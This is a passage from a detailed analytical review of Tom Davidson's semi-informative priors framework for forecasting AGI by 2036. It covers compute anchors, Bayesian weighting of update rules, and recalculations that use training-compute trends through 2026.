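*P* and *F* come from the figures above. *M* is harder to estimate, because the comparable inventions behind the 1/300 are evidence about years of work, not FLOP. One of Davidson's two solutions is an exchange rate, *X*. He assumes that one doubling of total research has the same chance of producing AGI as *X* doublings of the record compute, so a higher *X* makes compute matter less.

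A yearly first-trial probability of 1/300 implies a 50% chance of AGI within 299 years of typical research. At 4.3% growth, total research rises by 5.5 orders of magnitude in that time. If *X* is 5, the equivalent increase in compute is 27.3 orders of magnitude. The conservative forecast is therefore 3.3/(27.3 + 17.7 + 3.3), or 7%, and the aggressive one is about 12% (his table has 13%).

The value of 5 comes from an OpenAI study of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a standard test, by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 halvings. If AI research grew by 11% a year, total research roughly doubled over the same period. So one doubling of research had the same effect as about 5.5 doublings of compute.

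| Yearly first-trial probability | Calendar years | $100 million, *X* = 1 | $100 million, *X* = 5 | $100 million, *X* = 10 | $100 billion, *X* = 1 | $100 billion, *X* = 5 | $100 billion, *X* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 16% | 14% | 11% | 26% | 23% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 15% | 11% | 8.7% | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 13% | 7.0% | 4.4% | 22% | 13% | 8.1% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.6% | 15% | 5.5% | 3.1% |
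| 1/3000 | 0.52% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 0.58% | 8.1% | 2.1% | 1.1% |

(The heading of Davidson's aggressive table gives the spending as $100 million, a misprint for $100 billion.)

Davidson argues that an exchange rate of 5 is compatible with compute driving much of the progress in AI, because compute has doubled so often that its total effect can be large even if each doubling adds little. On his figures, record training compute doubled about 59 times between 1956 and 2020, while total research doubled fewer than ten times. At five doublings of compute to one of research, the growth in compute is equivalent to about 12 doublings of research, slightly more than research itself supplied.

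The estimate of *X* rests on one benchmark over one short period. Davidson thinks it may be too low, since researchers also do work that a fixed benchmark doesn't measure, such as inventing new kinds of model. It may also be too high, because the people who improved image recognition worked in a part of the field that was probably growing faster than 11% a year. If the relevant research grew by 21% a year, as attendance at the largest AI conferences did, it nearly quadrupled in those seven years. *X* would then be about 2.8, and the conservative forecast would be 9% instead of 7%. Davidson concedes that, strictly speaking, the isolated forecaster shouldn't know a finding like this, and he uses it only as a weak guide.

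### Brains, lifetimes and evolution

The other way to set *M* is to ask how much computation nature used to produce general intelligence. Davidson takes his figures from two colleagues. Joe Carlsmith's median estimate was that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would match the brain's performance on cognitive tasks, and Cotra estimated the computation involved in evolution. Three hypotheses follow:

- Brain debugging: the first AGI will need at least as much computing power as a brain, and its developers will have to run it for at least two weeks to find the faults. Two weeks is about 10⁶ seconds, so AGI cannot arrive before the record reaches 10²¹ FLOP.
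- Lifetime learning: a child becomes generally intelligent by learning, so there are even odds of AGI by the time a system uses as much computation as a brain does in its first 30 years. That is about 10⁹ seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Evolution: there are even odds of AGI by the time a system uses as much computation as took place in all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

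He doesn't literally believe any of them, but he finds them useful for checking the exchange rate. He turns them into two update rules. Under the lifetime anchor, the count starts in 1956 with $1 of compute, and the chance of AGI reaches 50% at 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the evolutionary anchor, the count starts at 10²¹ FLOP, the brain-debugging threshold, and the chance reaches 50% at 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The evolutionary anchor is the easier one to work through. From 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ is 20 orders of magnitude, so *M* is 20. GPT-3 used about 300 times the brain-debugging amount, so 2.5 orders of magnitude had passed by 2020. With 3.3 more by 2036, the probability of AGI is

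3.3 / (20 + 2.5 + 3.3) ≈ 13%.

In the aggressive case it is 6.3/(20 + 2.5 + 6.3), or 22%.

In 1956, $1 bought roughly 10^5.8 FLOP, 18.2 orders of magnitude below the lifetime anchor's halfway point of 10^24. By 2020, 17.7 of these had passed. The forecast is therefore 3.3/(18.2 + 17.7 + 3.3), or about 8.5%, and the aggressive case gives 15%. Davidson reports 8.9% and 16%, so his code presumably used slightly different inputs.

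### Why the cautious anchor gives the higher forecast

Assuming that AGI may take as much computation as evolution leads to an earlier forecast than assuming that a single human lifetime's worth might be enough, even though the first amount is 10¹⁷ times larger. The formula measures each amount from its own starting point, and the distances are nearly the same, at 20 and 18.2 orders of magnitude. The forecasts differ because AGI's failure to arrive by 2020 lowers the lifetime forecast more. AGI had almost even odds of arriving by then under the lifetime anchor, but little chance under the evolutionary anchor, which had been counting for only 2.5 orders of magnitude.

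If you kept even odds at 10⁴¹ FLOP but started the count in 1956, *M* would be 35.2 and the conservative forecast would drop to 5.9%. Brain debugging therefore more than doubles the forecast for 2036, even though Davidson classes it as a conservative hypothesis because it rules out an early AGI. It assumes that AGI could not have been developed before 10²¹ FLOP, so failures before that point don't lower the forecast.

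The forecast is fairly robust to uncertainty about the threshold. If matching the brain took a hundred times more computation than Carlsmith's median estimate, the threshold would be 10²³ FLOP and the conservative forecast would be 15%. If it took a hundred times less, the threshold would be 10¹⁹ FLOP and the forecast would be 11%.

Pairing the brain-debugging start with the lifetime hypothesis would have a far larger effect, giving forecasts of 30% to 50%. Davidson rejects the combination because 10²¹ and 10²⁴ are only three orders of magnitude apart, and he thinks the grounds are too speculative to justify that much confidence in AGI arriving within so narrow a range. The two ideas also conflict, because treating the lifetime figure as a rough midpoint allows that AGI might run on much less computation than a brain, which brain debugging rules out.

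### Spreading belief evenly up to evolution

With the evolutionary anchor, as with calendar years, each failed trial raises the amount of computation at which AGI has even odds of having arrived. By 2020 that amount had risen from 10⁴¹ FLOP, the computation of evolution, to about 10⁴⁶, a hundred thousand times as much. Anyone who regards evolution as an upper limit on what AGI should need would reject that result, and the framework handles such limits poorly.

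Davidson therefore considers a log-uniform distribution as an alternative, which spreads probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP. He sets aside a 20% chance that AGI needs more than 10⁴¹ FLOP, which leaves 4% for each of the 20 orders of magnitude. He counts 2.7 of them as ruled out by 2020, slightly more than the 2.5 above. Sharing their probability among the remaining possibilities raises the 4% to about 4.5%. The forecast is 3.3 × 4.5%, or 15%, in the conservative case and 29% in the aggressive one.

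Failure moves the two models' forecasts in opposite directions. Under the evolutionary anchor, the chance that the next tenfold rise in compute produces AGI starts at 4.8% and falls to 3.2% after ten orders of magnitude without success. Under the log-uniform model, it starts at 4% and rises to 6.7%, because fewer levels of compute remain at which AGI could first be developed. It reaches 17% for the last tenfold rise before 10⁴¹. If you trust evolution as an upper limit on the compute needed, failure at low levels of compute is a reason to expect success at higher levels, as in the log-uniform model. Without such a limit, failure is a reason to think developing AGI is harder than you supposed.

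### The average of 15%

Davidson gives the four models equal weight, and does the same for the two spending cases:

| Model | $100 million by 2036 | $100 billion by 2036 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate, *X* = 5, first-trial probability 1/300 | 7.0% | 13% | 10% |
| Lifetime anchor | 8.9% | 16% | 12% |
| Evolutionary anchor | 13% | 22% | 18% |
| Log-uniform | 15% | 29% | 22% |
| All four | 11% | 20% | 15% |

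(He prints 11% as the average for the exchange rate, but a footnote gives 9.5%, which is closer to the mean of the two cases.)

The 15% is nearly four times the forecast from calendar years and twice the one from research effort. Much of the difference comes from the start date. The evolutionary anchor and the log-uniform model both begin at 10²¹ FLOP, so weighting the models equally puts half the weight on a late start, far more than Davidson allows under the other trial definitions. He accepts this because he finds brain debugging plausible if compute drives progress. The two models that begin in 1956 average 11%, not much above the 8% from research effort.

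Late starts also make the estimate less sensitive to the number of virtual successes. Using 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the 15% only to 14%. The average for the lifetime anchor alone falls further, from 12% to 9.2%, because that anchor has a long record of failure. Davidson's preferred range for the compute definition is 2% to 25%, or 2% to 22% once he allows for 0.5 virtual successes.

### What happened to the largest training runs

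Davidson's two spending cases are themselves forecasts. Combined with the expected fall in the price of compute, they imply that the largest training run in 2036 would use about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the conservative case and 6.5 × 10²⁹ in the aggressive one.

The record for training compute came close to the conservative figure about eleven years early. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then passed the conservative figure in September 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times estimate that training the model took nearly an octillion calculations, fifty million times as many as OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018. That is about 9 × 10²⁶, or about 900 human lifetimes by the measure above.

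Training compute has grown faster than even the aggressive case assumed. At a constant growth rate from GPT-3 to that case's 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2036, the largest training run would have used about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. GPT-6 Astra used roughly thirteen times that. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the compute behind leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would reach the aggressive case's 2036 figure around the end of 2030.

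Most of the surprise was in spending. Davidson assumed that a dollar would buy about 33% more compute each year, and Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have improved somewhat faster since 2023, by 49% a year. The cost of the largest training run had to grow by only 21% a year in the conservative case and 87% in the aggressive case. Epoch AI has estimated that it actually grew 2.4-fold a year, with the most advanced models costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and its newer dashboard gives 3.5-fold. Spending therefore passed the conservative figure for 2036 within a few years, though it is still far below $100 billion.

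### The evolutionary anchor with current figures

What follows is a recalculation and not a result of Davidson's. It keeps the evolutionary anchor's start and halfway point, takes 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP as the record at the end of 2026, and assumes that nobody has built AGI by then. About 6 orders of magnitude have now passed since 10²¹ FLOP, where in 2020 the figure was 2.5. The result depends on how far the record rises in the next ten years:

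| Growth of the largest training run from 2027 | Record in 2036 (FLOP) | Further orders of magnitude | Chance of AGI from 2027 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows enough to end at the aggressive figure | 6.5 × 10²⁹ | 2.9 | 10% |
| Fivefold a year to 2030, then 49% a year from better chips alone | 6 × 10³⁰ | 3.8 | 13% |
| Fivefold a year throughout | 9 × 10³³ | 7.0 | 21% |

The last row is unrealistic. Even with chips improving by 49% a year, a run of that size would cost about $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output. The middle row follows Epoch AI's judgement that present trends look set to continue through 2030. But Epoch AI also attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and warns that compute could grow more slowly after 2027 if runs stop getting longer and developers don't compensate with more chips.

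The 13% in the middle row matches the original conservative forecast but covers ten years instead of sixteen. The record has already risen by the 3.3 orders of magnitude that the conservative case assumed for the whole period to 2036, so the trials behind the original 13% have in effect already been run. If Davidson had known in 2020 that compute would follow the middle row's path, the evolutionary anchor would have given him 25%, a little above his aggressive case.

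Running all four models on the middle row's assumptions gives 7% for the exchange rate, 9% for the lifetime anchor, 13% for the evolutionary anchor and 20% for the log-uniform model. The average is 12% for the ten years to 2036, compared with 15% for the original sixteen years. The change is small, even though the conservative case now looks too low by a factor of about 10,000, because the framework counts orders of magnitude, and four is a small number compared with the 20 or more that each model allows for before AGI.

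### Does the largest run still measure progress?

Until 2025 the record for training compute was a reasonable guide to which systems were best. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each new GPT model from OpenAI had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* finds that GPT-5's final training run was smaller than that of GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year and disappointed many people. Under Davidson's definition, GPT-5 therefore contributed no trials.

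Systems in that period improved by other means, mainly by learning to reason through a problem in many steps before answering. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of capability. Since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. The trend in training compute shows no matching jump. Because an index of test scores has no natural unit, these figures don't establish that the rate of progress more than doubled, but a count of record-breaking training runs would have missed the change entirely.

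GPT-6 has since gone back to using more compute, as Epoch AI had expected. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling it the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. There are plans for 400,000 chips. But OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and alignment work as well as the initial training on large amounts of data, so we can't attribute the improvement to size alone.

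The definition also leaves out algorithmic efficiency. If algorithms keep improving, a given amount of compute will achieve much more in 2036 than it did in 2020, but the definition counts both the same. If efficiency has kept improving at the ImageNet rate of 44-fold every seven years, counting the gains since 2020 as extra compute raises the middle row of the recalculation from 13% to 18%. That rate comes from image recognition in the 2010s, so the result only indicates the size of the effect, but the omission makes the forecast too low for anyone who thinks better algorithms bring AGI closer.

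Counting all research compute, as Davidson would have preferred, would solve part of the problem. Epoch AI thinks the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. By that measure, 2025 included many trials. Little such data existed in 2021, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and running their models. A forecaster could now use figures like these to define a trial, but would need to extend the series back to 1956 to count the failures.

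## How the rules are combined into 8%, and which inputs matter most

The three ways of counting trials give central forecasts of 4%, 8% and 15%. Davidson starts by giving each a third of the weight, which yields about 8%, with a range from 1.5% to 16%. He weights them equally because counting calendar years involves the least speculation, while counting research effort or compute uses more of the information in the yearly messages, and he finds these two considerations about equally persuasive.

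His final method also changes the weights over time. He calls the set of weights a hyperprior and updates it by Bayes' rule for every year without AGI. Update rules that gave AGI a higher probability of arriving by 2020 lose weight relative to the others. The initial weights must ignore everything that happened after 1956. If you give a rule a low initial weight because it made AGI too likely in the 1960s, and then lower its weight again because AGI didn't arrive, you count the same evidence twice.

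### Why the weights can't stay fixed

Davidson at first thought this revision was optional, and that fixed weights might even be better. An example shows why fixed weights don't work. Someone secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, each press of a button has an 80% chance of making a popping sound, and if it lands tails, the chance is 1%. The chance of a pop on the first press is the average of the two, 40.5%. You press and hear nothing. Silence was 99% likely if the coin landed tails but only 20% likely if it landed heads, so the probability of heads falls from 50% to 17%. The chance of a pop on the next press therefore falls to 14%, whereas fixed weights would leave it at 40.5%.

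Fixed weights also give two different answers to the same question. Suppose you give equal weight to two theories, one on which each press of the button has a 50% chance of making a sound and one on which the button never makes a sound. You can calculate the chance of a sound within the first three presses under each theory, which is 7/8 for the first and zero for the second, and then average them to get 7/16, or 44%. Or you can go press by press. With fixed weights, every press has a 25% chance of a sound, so the chance of at least one sound is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. The second answer conflicts with your belief that there is a 50% chance the button will never make a sound. A bookmaker could use the gap between the two answers to sell you a set of bets that loses money whatever the button does.

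The conflict disappears if you revise the weights. After one silent press the weight on the working button falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and after two it falls to 1/5. The chances of a sound on the three presses are then 1/4, 1/6 and 1/10, and

1 − 3/4 × 5/6 × 9/10 = 7/16,

the same as before. For AGI, you can likewise go year by year and revise the weights each time, or average the rules' forecasts for the whole period to 2036 using the weights as they stood at the end of 2020.

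### Equal weights on 1/100 and 1/1000

Suppose that in 1956 you gave equal weight to two rules, one with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and the other with 1/1000, both with yearly trials and one virtual success. The chance of 64 failures in a row was 99/163, or 61%, under the 1/100 rule and 999/1063, or 94%, under the 1/1000 rule. Because the weights started equal, their ratio after those failures is 0.607 to 0.940, which gives the 1/100 rule a weight of 39% and the 1/1000 rule 61%.

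On their own, the two rules give forecasts of 8.9% and 1.5% for 2036. With equal weights the average is 5.2%, and with the revised weights it is 4.4%. Davidson made the same calculation for other combinations:

| First-trial probabilities with equal initial weight | Weights in 2020 | Forecast with fixed weights | Forecast with revised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100, 1/1000 | 39%, 61% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
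| 1/10, 1/100 | 17%, 83% | 13% | 10% |
| 1/10, 1/100, 1/1000 | 7.4%, 36%, 56% | 9.5% | 5.4% |
| 1/1000, 1/10,000 | 49%, 51% | 0.82% | 0.80% |

The revision changes the result by less than one percentage point within his preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100. It matters much more when one of the rules is very optimistic, because that rule then loses most of its weight.

The same thing happens when the rules count different kinds of trial. Davidson paired the calendar-year rule at 1/300 with several others, starting each pair at equal weight. The compute rule with an exchange rate of 1 and aggressive spending fell to a weight of 23%, and the pair's forecast dropped from 13% to 8.3%. The evolutionary anchor, with its late start, gained weight instead, and its pair's forecast rose from 13% to 14%. (He prints its new weight as 55%, but the inputs in the previous section give 52%.)

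Mixing several first-trial probabilities spreads belief about *p* more widely than a single rule does, so each failure lowers the estimate more, as it would with fewer virtual successes. Davidson checked whether he should raise the number of virtual successes to compensate. With half a virtual success, a century of failure lowers an estimate of 1/300 to 1/500. If you split the weight equally between 1/200 and 1/600, which also average 1/300, the same century lowers the estimate to 1/550. Raising the number of virtual successes to 0.65 brings it back to 1/500, so the correction is small.

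### Impossibility as one more rule

All of these rules imply that AGI will arrive eventually if people keep increasing the inputs. To allow for AGI never arriving, you can add a rule with a first-trial probability of zero. Under this rule, every year is certain to pass without AGI, so the rule gains weight each year that AGI doesn't arrive.

Suppose the rule starts with 20% of the weight and the other 80% is on yearly trials with a first-trial probability of 1/300. That rule gave 64 failures a probability of 299/363, or 82%. The weight on impossibility at the end of 2020 is therefore

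0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.824) = 23%,

and the forecast falls from 4.2% to 77% of that, or 3.2%. Most of the drop comes from the initial weight, which would have taken the forecast to 3.4% without any revision.

| First-trial probability | Weight on impossibility in 2020, starting from 20% | Forecast with that weight | Forecast with no weight on impossibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
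| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/200 | 25% | 4.3% | 5.7% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% | 12% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 7.7% | 16% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% | 18% |

The third column rises and then falls, with the forecast peaking at 8.2% for a first-trial probability of about 1/33. It falls because, if you thought AGI would be easy assuming it was possible, 64 years without it should make you suspect that it isn't possible. At a first-trial probability of 1/10, 64 failures had only a 12% chance if AGI was possible, so two thirds of the weight ends up on impossibility. With Laplace's 1/2, that weight would reach 94% and the forecast would be only 1.1%.

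Davidson finds such large shifts towards impossibility implausible. He treats them as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20 and a weak reason to keep it below 1/100. The shifts follow correctly from the starting assumptions, so anyone who finds the conclusion hard to believe has reason to doubt the high first-trial probability.

Davidson notes that the table may exaggerate the effect. If you chose 1/300 because you wanted a 25% chance of success in the first century, adding a 20% chance of impossibility lowers that chance to 20%. To get back to 25%, you would have to raise the first-trial probability to about 1/221, which gives a forecast of 4.0%. You don't need this adjustment if you chose the 25% without considering impossibility.

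In his final estimates, Davidson raised the weight on impossibility to account for a less extreme view, that AGI needs so many separate achievements that a century of work has almost no chance of producing it. He considers it unreasonable to be confident of this view but reasonable to give it some weight. For a forecast that ends in 2036, it is practically the same as the view that AGI is impossible.

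### The low, central and high estimates

These are the full inputs and results:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Start date for calendar years and research | 1956 | 1956 | 2000 |
| Yearly growth of AI research | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2036 | not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
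| Initial weight: calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight: research effort | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight: compute, exchange rate of 5 | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| Initial weight: compute, lifetime anchor | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Initial weight: compute, evolutionary anchor | 0% | 15% | 20% |
| Initial weight: AGI is impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **Chance of AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
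| **Chance of AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

Davidson says he set the weights by intuition, and he offers an online tool for readers who want to set their own. Halpern also objected to merging the rules into a single number. The log-uniform model gets no weight here, though it had a quarter of the weight in the compute average.

The report prints the central figure as 7.3% in a footnote, 7.5% in the table of final inputs and 8% in the summary. Reworking it from the formulas in the earlier sections gives 7.4%:

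| Rule | Initial weight | Probability it gave to no AGI by 2020 | Weight in 2020 | Its own forecast for 2036 | Contribution in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 33% | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| Research effort | 30% | 65% | 26% | 8.0% | 2.1 |
| Compute, exchange rate | 5% | 61% | 4% | 8.8% | 0.4 |
| Compute, lifetime anchor | 10% | 51% | 7% | 11% | 0.7 |
| Compute, evolutionary anchor | 15% | 89% | 18% | 16% | 2.8 |
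| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% | 0% | 0 |

The evolutionary anchor starts with 15% of the weight and supplies nearly two fifths of the forecast. Dropping it and sharing its weight proportionally among the other rules would lower the central estimate to 5.5%. This is awkward because the estimate is meant to avoid any detailed picture of how people will build AGI, and the anchor relies on guesses about how much computation brains and evolution used. Revising the weights made little difference to this forecast, which would have been 7.6% if they had stayed fixed.

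The report is also inconsistent about the high estimate. The main text says AI research grows by 16% a year in this case, but the appendix of exact inputs gives 11% for the research rule. The appendix lists 16% beside one of the compute rules, which doesn't need the figure, so the number is probably in the wrong row. The same reworking gives 17.9% if research grows by 16% a year and 16.7% if it grows by 11%, and only the first result rounds to the published 18%.

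The estimates for 2100 also depend on how fast inputs grow after 2036. Davidson assumes that from then on, the growth of AI research slows to 4.3% a year, spending on the largest training run stays constant, and the price of compute halves every two and a half years. Because inputs grow more slowly, later years contain fewer trials. In the central case, about two fifths of the probability up to 2100 falls in the first 16 of the 80 years.

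### Which inputs matter most

Davidson summarizes the effect of the inputs in a table that combines each trial definition with several first-trial probabilities:

| Trial definition | Low first-trial probability, cautious forecasts of inputs | Central values | High first-trial probability, aggressive forecasts of inputs | The same, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
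| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson concludes that the first-trial probability is the most important and most uncertain input. Its effect looks larger than it is in the lower two rows of the table, however, because the forecasts of growth and spending change with it. As he points out, someone who thinks AGI is hard has no particular reason to expect slow growth in research. If that growth is held at 11%, raising the first-trial probability from 1/1000 to 1/100 raises the research forecast from 3.3% to 13%, instead of from 2% to 15%. This is still a factor of four, while changing the trial definition from calendar years to research effort roughly doubles the central forecast.

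The ranking changes once he has combined the rules. The next table is a recalculation, not one of Davidson's. It starts from the central case at 7.4% and changes one input at a time:

| Input | Lower setting | Forecast | Higher setting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial definition | Calendar years only | 3.7% | Compute only | 12% |
| First-trial probability | 1/1000 | 4.8% | 1/100 | 10% |
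| Start date | 1956 for every rule | 5.8% | 2000 for calendar years and research | 8.1% |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2036 | $100 million | 6.6% | $100 billion | 8.8% |
| Initial weight on impossibility | 20% | 6.3% | 0% | 8.5% |
| Growth of AI research | 7% | 6.8% | 16% | 7.7% |

The trial definition now matters most, though using only one definition is a more extreme change than moving the first-trial probability to either end of Davidson's range. The first-trial probability matters less than before because the lifetime and evolutionary anchors, which have a quarter of the initial weight, don't use it. Lowering it to 1/3000 would still leave the combined forecast at 3.6%. A reader who thinks AGI is far harder than Davidson does therefore has to reject the biological anchors as well as his comparable inventions.

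The number of virtual successes matters little in the central case, where Davidson finds that using 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the forecast from 7.3% to 6.6%. It matters more under optimistic assumptions. With a high first-trial probability and a 1956 start for most rules, the same change lowers the three forecasts from 9% to 6.5%, from 15% to 9%, and from 22% to 13%.

He also reports that starting the calendar-year and research rules in 2000 raises the central estimate only to 7.4%, which looks too low. A 2000 start raises the calendar-year rule from 4.2% to 4.8% and the research rule from 8% to 10%. These two rules hold more than half the weight, so the combined forecast should rise to about 8%, as in the table above.

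### Does past failure justify a very low forecast?

Davidson thinks decades of failure to build AGI are weaker evidence against its arriving soon than people sometimes claim. He argues that failure up to 2020 tends to rule out forecasts above 15% for 2036 but doesn't justify forecasts below 5%. To go lower, you must either have expected, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, or rely on evidence that the framework leaves out, such as the limits of current systems.

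His low estimate fits this claim. With the same inputs and no failures yet, the chance of AGI in the first 16 years of effort would have been about 1.5%. After 64 years of failure, the chance for the next 16 years is 1.3%, so the estimate is low almost entirely because of the starting assumptions.

A harder test is how far failure alone can lower the forecast of someone who was almost certain of early success. With one virtual success, their chance for the next 16 years is about 16/(*n* + 16) after *n* failed years. That is 20% after 64 years. It would take 304 years of failure to reach 5%, and nearly 1,600 to reach 1%. Starting the count in 5000 BC, with ancient years weighted by technological progress, still gives 5% to 7% for a first-trial probability of 1/2. Using fewer than about 0.23 virtual successes would bring the 64-year figure below 5%, but Davidson's reasons for rejecting such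 low values seem sound.

The claim fails for some mixtures of rules. Suppose you gave equal weight in 1956 to first-trial probabilities of 1/2 and 1/1000. You would have put the chance of AGI in the first 16 years at 48%. After 64 failures, almost all the weight would be on 1/1000, and those failures alone would have lowered the chance for the next 16 years to 1.8%. Davidson mentions this pair in a footnote as a counterexample with extreme weights. Laplace's rule with a 20% chance of impossibility, discussed earlier, is another counterexample, and Davidson uses that 20% weight in his own low estimate.

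Like a very low number of virtual successes, these mixtures express a belief that AGI would be either easy or nearly impossible. The usual argument from decades of failure omits this belief, but can't justify a figure anywhere near 1% without it. Davidson's lesson is therefore correct for people who were unsure how hard AGI would be and spread their belief fairly smoothly, as he recommends.

The 15% ceiling is less secure, because a late start date excludes most of the failures that lower the forecast. Davidson's high estimate of 18% exceeds that ceiling. If every rule in that estimate started in 1956, the result would be about 10%.

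### What the range from 1% to 18% means

The range between the low and high estimates shows how far the forecast moves across sets of inputs that Davidson considers defensible. He calls the two estimates "reasonable bounds", but also says they are quite extreme, since each combines several independent choices that all push the forecast the same way. His executive summary uses the term "confidence interval", but the range is not one in the statistical sense. A 90% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 90% of cases, whereas Davidson's range is not based on a sample and he attaches no such percentage to it.

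A forecaster who is unsure which set of inputs is right can reduce the range to a single forecast by treating the three sets as rules in a larger hyperprior. If the sets start with equal weight in 1956, updating on the failures up to 2020 leaves 40% of the weight on the low set, 32% on the central one and 29% on the high one. The combined forecast is again about 8%.

People with different judgements can still get forecasts outside the range. Two of the single-rule forecasts in Davidson's summary table, 25% for research effort and 28% for compute, are well above 18%. A reader who used only calendar years, with a first-trial probability of 1/3000, would get 0.5%.

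## Whether a constant chance per trial is an acceptable model

Nearly every forecast so far assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance *p* of producing AGI. Taken literally, this is false. People build complicated technologies in stages, and nobody in 1957 had the computers or the theory to build AGI, so the chance that year was practically zero. Yet the central calendar-year rule gives 1957 a chance of 1/300, the highest of any year. Its estimate falls slowly to 1/364 for 2021, though the real chance presumably rose over those decades.

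Davidson accepts that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic. In his companion piece he calls this a "seemingly strong objection", but argues that his results are driven by the choice of inputs rather than the mathematical form. He defends the model in the full report and, at greater length, in his reply to Hájek and Strasser's review.

### Does a first trial exist?

One could go further and deny that "the first trial" means anything. For example, in 1879 Thomas Edison's team made an electric light bulb whose carbonised cotton thread glowed for long enough to be useful. But Humphry Davy had made metal glow with an electric current at the start of the century, and inventors had been patenting lamps since the 1840s. It is hard to pick one year as the first attempt, and harder to believe that the chance of success in that year tells you much about later ones, because the chance rose from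 almost zero to close to certain.

Edison's own search does seem very much like a series of equal trials, and a defender of the framework could cite it in reply. His team tried one material after another without knowing which would work. But the search was a short episode at the end of a long effort, and the framework applies a constant chance to the whole effort.

A better reply is that the framework doesn't need a real first trial. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to a 25% chance of success within a century, and you can choose the 25% without considering 1957. The exact starting year also makes little difference. If you believe AGI had no chance in the field's first ten years, Davidson suggests starting the count in 1966, which only changes the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 4.3%.

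A later start deals with only part of the problem, as he admits. The chance would jump from zero to its highest value at the end of 1966, although it should have risen gradually, and the need to work in stages could still affect the chance in later years. This argument also can't justify postponing the start for very long, because someone who is deeply unsure how hard AGI is can't be confident that it was out of reach for 30 years.

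### Several goals that must all be met

Davidson also changes the model to include more than one goal. To find the chance that by 2036 physicists will have a unified theory, someone will have stood on Mars, and builders will have finished a tower more than a kilometre high, you would estimate each chance separately and multiply them. AGI may be similar. By definition it covers driving, teaching, consulting and much else, and it may need several separate breakthroughs, for example in planning, memory and learning from few examples. A model with a single goal is accurate only if all these tasks and breakthroughs are closely linked. If even two of them are roughly independent, a model with more than one goal is better.

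In this conjunctive model, each goal has its own first-trial probability, and its estimated chance per trial falls with each failure. AGI arrives when researchers have met every goal. The chance of meeting a given goal within *m* years is *m*/(*N* − 1 + *m*), as before. For *k* independent goals with the same inputs, the chance of meeting them all is that fraction to the power *k*.

Take two goals at 1/100 each. Each has a 100/199 chance of success within a century, so the chance of both is 25%, the same as for a single goal at 1/300. The chance that researchers would have met both by the end of 2020 is (64/163)², or 15.4%, and by the end of 2036 it is (80/179)², or 20.0%. Given that AGI had not arrived by 2020, the forecast is

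(20.0 − 15.4) / (100 − 15.4) = 5.4%,

compared with 4.2% for the single goal.

The yearly chance of AGI is now 1 in 10,000 in 1957. It rises above the single-goal estimate after about 33 years, peaks at about 1 in 290 around 2026, and then declines slowly. Davidson finds this pattern intuitive, since AGI seems more likely to have arrived in 1970 than in 1957.

The next table adds more goals, with their first-trial probability set to keep the chance of AGI in the first century at about 25%. Davidson reports the forecasts for one, two and 100 goals, and the rows between were recalculated.

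| Independent goals | First-trial probability of each | Chance of AGI in the first ten years | Chance of AGI by 2036, given failure up to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/300 | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 1/100 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 1/60 | 0.3% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 1/33 | 0.08% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 1/16 | 0.01% | 6.6% |
| 100 | about 1/2.4 | practically zero | 6.9% |

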